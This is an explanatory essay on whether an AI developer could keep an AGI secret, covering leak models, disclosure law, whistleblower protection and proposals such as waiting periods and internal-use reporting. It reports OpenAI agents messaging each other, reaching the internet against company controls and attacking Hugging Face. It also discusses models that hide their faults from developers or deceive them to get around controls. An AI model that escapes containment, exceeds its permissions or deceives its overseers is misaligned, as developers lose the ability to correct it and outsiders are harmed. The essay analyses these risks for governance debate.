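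This makes the attack a closer parallel to a hidden AGI than the Mythos leak is. OpenAI could keep its staff quiet and its files private, but it could not control what Hugging Face noticed or published. The risk of this kind of exposure grows when a developer uses its system more or contains it poorly. An AGI that made no mistakes, or that understood the need for secrecy and cooperated, might never cause such an incident.

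The attack also showed how slowly news can travel inside a company. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how significant this was. The public found out a day after OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, so most of the delay came from ignorance rather than concealment.

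Even so, an accident can prove that a powerful model exists without showing outsiders what else it can do. OpenAI's first statement gave no measure of how much more capable the new model was. The company released further details at a security conference on 5 August and in a 37-page report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

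### Why a true report might change nothing

People have claimed many times that a company has secretly built AGI. In 2023, Altman wrote on Reddit that "AGI has been achieved internally". An anonymous account called Jimmy Apples, which had correctly predicted some of OpenAI's plans, had made a similar claim. Altman later said he was "memeing", or joking, as Johannes C. recounts in the forum post *'First Contact' with AGI*.

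In December 2024, OpenAI employee Vahid Kazemi wrote on X that in his opinion the company had already achieved AGI. He meant that its systems were "better than most humans at most tasks", though not better than every human at any task. Firstpost's *OpenAI employee claims they have already achieved AGI, keeping it under wraps* (2024) presented this as a secret. But Kazemi posted days after OpenAI released o1 and defended the abilities of models like it, so he seems to have been arguing about the definition of AGI rather than revealing a hidden system.

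A real leak could look exactly like these posts. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance that a company is hiding AGI. Suppose also that somebody posts an unsupported claim about it in 90% of months if the company is hiding AGI, and in 30% of months if it isn't. Seeing such a post should raise the reader's estimate only to about 6%. If convincing internal documents appear in 30% of months when the secret is real and in 0.1% when it is not, seeing them should raise the estimate to about 86%. The example shows why the Mythos drafts informed people and a post on X might not. The drafts were on Anthropic's own system, two researchers had found them separately, and the company confirmed the main claim the same day.

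Hagen argues that confessions and leaks often fail to convince experts or the mainstream press, so a conspiracy can survive them. The Tuskegee study is an extreme example. Its researchers published results in medical journals for decades, but most Americans heard about it only when a newspaper story appeared in 1972.

The leak model can allow for this by lowering *p*. If only one leak in ten convinces people, and each leak is judged on its own evidence, *p* drops from 1% to 0.1%. The chance that insiders inform the public within six months then falls from over 99.9% to 63% for 2,000 insiders, and from 22% to 2.5% for 50. A dishonest developer could lower these chances further by encouraging false rumours, so that a true one attracts less attention.

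### Whether automated research would reduce the number of insiders

AI workers could make a secret easier to keep by replacing people who might reveal it. A few dozen researchers might eventually direct thousands of AI systems doing work that now needs thousands of employees. In the leak model with *p* at 1%, cutting the number of insiders from 2,000 to 50 lowers the six-month chance of a leak from near certainty to 22%. The company could also read everything its AI workers write and erase their memories, which no human employee would accept.

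It would be hard to get the number down to 50, though. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, points out that arguments about leaks cannot rule out a conspiracy that starts small and never needs new members. An AI company would instead start with a large staff and try to reduce the number who know. Employees who built the previous model would know roughly how good the next one should be, even after the company moved or dismissed them. Grimes expects that when conspirators disappear quickly, panic and disunity spread among those who remain, making each of them more likely to talk. Mass dismissals at a successful AI company might have a similar effect, and journalists would want to know the reason for them.

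Some people outside the research team would also have to know something. Security staff would need to know what they were protecting, and board members would ask why so much computing power was going to one project. The company could give each group only the facts it needed. Hagen notes that military planners have used this method to limit the damage from any one leak. But it slows down work that requires people to share what they know.

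The AI workers might leak the secret themselves. In July, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and reached the internet although the company had tried to prevent both. Copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so 10,000 of them are more like one insider than 10,000 separate ones. Adding copies hardly increases the risk if the model reliably keeps secrets, but anything that prompts one copy to send information outside may prompt hundreds to do the same.

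Automated research would therefore probably make secrecy easier, but more so after a year or two than at the start, when many of the people who built the first AGI will still be on staff.

### Who would find out first

Competitors could discover a secret AGI while the public remained unaware of it. They would probably be among the first to suspect it, because they hire each other's staff, share suppliers and investors, and can interpret weak clues. A code name or a sudden change in how a company uses its chips means little to most people, but a rival's chief scientist might guess that the company had built an AGI. The rival could then work harder or try to recruit somebody who knew more, and it would have little reason to tell the public that it was behind.

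Foreign governments might know even earlier if they had a spy in the company, as the Soviet Union did in the Manhattan Project, or access to its computers. They would usually keep the discovery to themselves, since revealing it could expose the source.

The public needs stronger evidence than a competitor or a spy agency does, and has fewer ways of getting it. If thousands of people at a company knew, rumours would probably reach specialists within weeks. Without documents, an accident or an official confirmation, most other people could remain unsure for six months or more, so Kokotajlo's prediction of some months of secrecy is realistic. Such a company would find it much harder to keep the secret for several years, because staff would leave, files would accumulate, and each use of the system would risk exposing it. A small government project with cleared staff and no product to sell might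 manage it, particularly if it rarely used the system.

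## Who must be told, and whether secrecy can be justified

A company that could keep AGI secret for months may still have a legal duty to tell somebody. Suppose that on Monday, 1 March 2027, a large AI company based in California and listed on Nasdaq concludes that one of its models is AGI. Only its own staff use the model, nothing has gone wrong, and the company has no plans to release it.

### What state law requires

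California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes its strictest requirements on companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Every three months, such a company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of AI. If the company sent its last summary on 26 February, officials might not learn about the new model until late May.

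Even then, they might not learn that it is AGI. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company can assess that risk accurately without mentioning how much ordinary work its model can do. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the law does not specify what information developers should disclose about internal deployments. The public would not see the summary, because the law exempts it from public-records requests. The company has to publish a report on a new model only when it gives outsiders access.

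Other parts of SB 53 could matter sooner. The company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reaching AGI does not itself count as an incident, though a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, so it could decline to discuss a rumour but could not safely claim that the models pose no such risk. Finally, it must follow its own published safety framework, so a promise to announce AGI would be enforceable if the framework included one. However, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company with tens of billions in revenue.

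New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, also requires confidential quarterly summaries of internal risk, according to Charnock and colleagues. It requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours. The company's lawyers would also have to check Illinois's frontier AI measure, SB 315.

Companies can meet such duties without being very informative. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it needs to. He also suspects that a determined company could game any risk report, however it was specified.

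### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which companies can meet by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the code, a company sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including how it has used the model to develop or evaluate other models, which officials would probably want to know about a secret AGI. The report is due when the company puts the model on the European market, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before then. If the company never sold the model in Europe, the AI Office might never receive a report on it.

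The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, and the code says they should do so within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of this duty unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. If companies and lawyers disagree about whether a break-in counts, they are unlikely to treat a successful test result as reportable.

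### What a listed company owes its investors

Shareholders would care about AGI more than almost any other news, but American securities law does not generally require a company to disclose important news immediately. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), investors sued a company for not disclosing a coming international restriction on a type of fuel oil that its subsidiary stored. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that investors cannot sue over silence alone under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main anti-fraud rule, but can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to telling them that he had dessert.

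A company that built the first AGI could say nothing at first. Listed US companies must report certain events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, within four business days, but a research breakthrough is not on the list. Nasdaq also requires its listed companies to promptly disclose news likely to affect their share price, except in unusual circumstances.

The company's earlier statements could cause it more trouble. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, shows how much an AI company may have said before it reaches AGI. The filing has 93 pages of risk factors. It warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also says new models could inherit flaws from the models that helped build them, and that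 these flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan.

A warning that something could happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. The federal appeals court that covers California let claims of this kind proceed against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023. It would be legally dangerous for the invented company to repeat a published warning like Anthropic's unchanged in its next quarterly report if its AGI was already improving itself faster than staff could test it. That report would be due in mid-May, about eleven weeks after the Monday. The company could probably satisfy the law by writing that AI now does most of its research, without using the word AGI.

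The rules are stricter when a company sells new shares to the public. Investors can sue over a registration statement that leaves out a fact the law requires, even if nothing else in it is misleading. The Court contrasted this rule with Rule 10b-5(b) in *Macquarie*. A company that reached AGI a week before its listing would therefore be less free to stay silent than one that reached it a week after.

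Employees who know about the AGI are not allowed to trade on that knowledge either. If the company stopped thousands of staff from selling their shares without explaining why, they would start guessing at the reason. It could stop only the few dozen who knew, but then anyone who found out which employees were restricted would know whom to ask.

| Rule | Who would hear | When | What the public would see |
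|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's emergency services office | By about the end of May | Nothing |
| RAISE Act | New York State officials | By about the end of May | Nothing |
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | When the model goes on sale in Europe, so possibly never | At most a summary |
| Securities law | Investors | Mid-May, if an unchanged filing would mislead them | A carefully worded filing |

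### Who could safely speak up

SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. It covers only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, so it does not protect someone who calls a newspaper. An engineer whose only complaint was that the public deserved to know about AGI would have no clear protection even if they went to the attorney general, because the company's silence might be legal.

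A stock market listing gives employees another way to report concerns. US federal law protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress, and the Securities and Exchange Commission forbids contracts that would stop people from contacting it. An employee who thought the May filing was misleading could report it under these rules. European law offers broader protection. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of AI Act breaches, and it protects some people who go public when they reasonably believe the danger is imminent.

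Legal protection may not be enough if speaking out is expensive. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Most people would not take that risk. OpenAI later dropped the threat to employees' shares.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor or board member might learn about an AGI this way, but would owe confidentiality to the company.

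Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for all companies to accept them. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz praises both commitments but reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because they would see its intellectual property.

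An evaluator at the invented company would probably hear about the AGI within days, but whether anyone else heard would depend on the evaluator's contract. A company with the redaction rights that Anthropic had over METR's report could remove the sentence disclosing the AGI. If evaluators could always publish a short statement of how capable the best internal model is, they could reveal the AGI without exposing the company's methods.

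OpenAI has disclosed more about its technical progress than any law requires. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published measurements of how well the company's models predict text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, its average error over *N* pieces is:

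**log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ**

Lower scores are better, and perfect prediction would score zero. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that one model, after an upgrade, began solving long-standing mathematical problems at a score of about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as the formula does, the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigned to the correct piece rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

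Outsiders could see from these figures that OpenAI had sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of 13 models, found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one. The new trend is based on less than a year of models and could easily break. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

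Rivals and the public could learn from the scores that a much stronger model existed, but not whether it was AGI, because the scores describe a model before the later training and tools that can transform what it does. Microsoft's AI chief also objects that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Still, Pachocki published OpenAI's scores knowing that competitors would see more clearly where the company stood, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a reply in which Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

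OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on limits based partly on such scores, and to prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the company has not proposed a first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty for violations.

### The case against secrecy

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would cause a race that the least careful or most aggressive developer would win. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, he now argues that rivals will race anyway and that only international coordination could slow them much. He also used to treat openness as a choice between publishing a model's weights and telling people nothing, but now sees public reporting and monitored outside access as a compromise.

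He also used to think the best way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. He now expects the situation to be so chaotic that good people will be tempted to seize it too, and he thinks there is a real alternative in which nobody gains that much power.

Kokotajlo's safety argument depends on the risk that an AI will try to hide its own faults. Developers can notice and correct an AI that simply behaves badly, but one that hides the problem is much more dangerous. A single failure of this kind could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers. Kokotajlo expects at least a few such failures if development is hurried and largely automated. In a secret project, perhaps a few dozen people would be looking for them.

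A company that limits the number of insiders to prevent leaks also has fewer people who might find a hidden fault. The simple leak model can also be used to estimate this effect. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of noticing a particular fault. Thirty reviewers would have a 26% chance of catching it, and 300 would have a 95% chance. In practice, reviewers with the same training and tools would tend to miss the same things, so the gain from adding reviewers would be smaller.

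A small group would also make decisions that affect everyone. Kokotajlo asks, for example, which side an AGI should take if the government and the company's leaders disagree, and whether it should alert the public if those leaders abuse their power. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They correctly calculated that it would not, but nobody outside the project could check their work or object to the risk. Kokotajlo expects similar arguments about AGI, with fewer calculations and more speculation. People whose lives depend on such a decision have a claim to know about it, even if the insiders are right.

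The weakest part of his case is the claim that openness would do little harm because rivals are already racing as hard as they can and China would find out anyway. Without an announcement, China might find out months later, and smaller states and criminal groups might not find out at all. Openness would still be justified if it exposed a catastrophic fault, but outsiders would need enough access to find one, and a press release alone would not give them that.

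### The case for limited secrecy

Physicists debated a similar question in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues not to publish evidence that splitting uranium might release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway that April, and within days physicists in Germany were telling their government that nuclear explosives might be possible. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement that showed graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists wrongly ruled graphite out and relied on heavy water, which was much harder to get.

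The episode suggests that withholding information can slow a dangerous rival, but it also shows that silence can attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission, concluded that the subject had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. Rivals in AI already know what everyone is trying to build, so they would learn less from an announcement of AGI than physicists learned from the 1939 papers, though it would still confirm that somebody had succeeded.

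Preventing theft is another respectable reason to delay an announcement. Anthropic's prospectus mentions spies who apply for jobs under false identities and outsiders who pressure employees to share data, according to CBS News. A few weeks can make a real difference to security. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues while it delayed training its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But Anthropic told the public about that delay before it was over, so the security work did not depend on secrecy.

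Security researchers have a long-standing custom that shows how secrecy can be justified. They report a software flaw privately to the company that can fix it, then publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days. The delay protects the people who are not told, and the deadline prevents the company from ignoring the flaw. A developer whose AGI had discovered thousands of flaws could follow the same custom. However, the custom justifies hiding the AGI itself only if the news would send criminals looking for the same flaws before anyone could fix them.

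Fear of mass panic justifies much less secrecy. Sociologists have found since the 1950s that people rarely panic in disasters and more often help one another. Financial trouble is more likely, because selling shares or withdrawing savings can be a sensible response to frightening news. A company could reduce that danger by announcing AGI after markets close on a Friday and warning financial regulators a few days earlier. Wanting to avoid a public demand to stop the project is a poor justification for silence, since such a demand is not panic.

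If the developer told only the government, officials could protect the model, warn hospitals and power companies, and check the developer's safety claims without informing every rival. But telling only the president's circle would create the small and powerful group that Kokotajlo fears. Telling Congress too would help, and officials could copy an existing procedure. When the president orders an especially sensitive covert operation, he may limit notice to eight congressional leaders from both parties. However, these leaders usually can't consult experts or tell their colleagues, so they may have little power to object.

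Secrecy is easier to defend when the developer writes down in advance what it is waiting for and when the wait will end. The invented company could give this statement to a regulator on the Monday and authorize the regulator to publish it if the company missed its deadline. If the company refused, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that it was only waiting for security work.

### Proposed remedies and their costs

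Charnock and colleagues want developers to report on four aspects of the models they use internally:

- **capabilities**, such as benchmark scores and how the models differ from public ones;
- **usage**, including which tasks they do and how long they work without human direction;
- **safety mitigations**, such as monitoring, and whether anyone has tried to defeat it;
- **governance**, including who has access and which uses the company forbids.

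The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details. The company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of these models changed significantly. An honest account of how the AGI differed from public models would come close to announcing it. Charnock and colleagues accept that publishing some figures, such as those showing a sudden shift of computing power towards internal research, could make the race worse. They would send those figures only to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality. They also acknowledge that reports are hard to verify without access to the models.

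Stix and colleagues focus on controlling internal use, proposing rules about who may use a model and for what, a technical team to monitor it, and an oversight board to approve its deployment. They also propose that companies share selected information with governments and prepare joint emergency plans with them. These measures would reveal less to rivals than the summaries Charnock and colleagues propose, but they could leave the public knowing nothing.

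Amodei's November proposals would give officials more power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants companies to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and regulators to be able to block internal use. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version.

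The length of the waiting period matters because Anthropic has been finishing new models every month or two. Under a 90-day rule, Model 2, which Anthropic finished training in July 2026, could not have helped develop more capable models until about October. Under a 14-day rule, it could have started by mid-August at the latest. But a waiting period does not require the company to tell the public anything. Tech Trenches also points out that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's version and that the company decides which work counts as safety research, a distinction that is easy to blur.

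Patel would close this gap by requiring the company to release the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. He argues that a model too dangerous for customers is certainly too dangerous to build the next generation of AI, because a fault could spread to every later model. Before trusting a model with this work, he says, a company must already solve every problem that a public release would require it to solve. He would allow the public version to refuse to do advanced AI research, so that rivals could not use it for that.

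His argument works well for models that deceive or escape their developers, but less well for misuse. A perfectly obedient AGI might be safe with a few hundred vetted researchers but still help a terrorist who found a way around its safeguards. The company would have to solve that problem before release, but solving it would do little to make the internal research safer. The rule would also expose the model to distillation and penalise caution, since every extra week of testing would delay the company's research.

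Amodei's rule would let the invented company use its AGI to build a successor from 30 April or 30 May, depending on the length of the wait, without announcing anything. Under Patel's rule, if preparing the safeguards took four months, the public would get the AGI on 1 July and the company could start using it to build a successor on 29 September.

| Proposal | What the public would learn | Main cost |
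|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues' reports | A summary of what the system can do and how the company uses it | Clues for rivals |
| Stix and colleagues' controls | Possibly nothing | Slower internal work |
| Amodei's waiting period | Nothing, unless other rules require it | 60 to 90 days of slower research |
| Patel's amendment | What the system can do, by using it | Distillation, misuse and a longer delay |
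| Kokotajlo's reporting and access | Internal test scores and the evidence for safety | A greater risk of theft, and information for rivals |

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Such a ban would give a developer whose system came close to the legal limit a new reason to hide how capable it was.

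A company could evade any of these rules by not admitting that the model exists. Patel's amendment, for example, does nothing if regulators don't know which model helped build the next one. Embedded evaluators could find out by examining training records and computing use, but only if the company did not control which records they saw.
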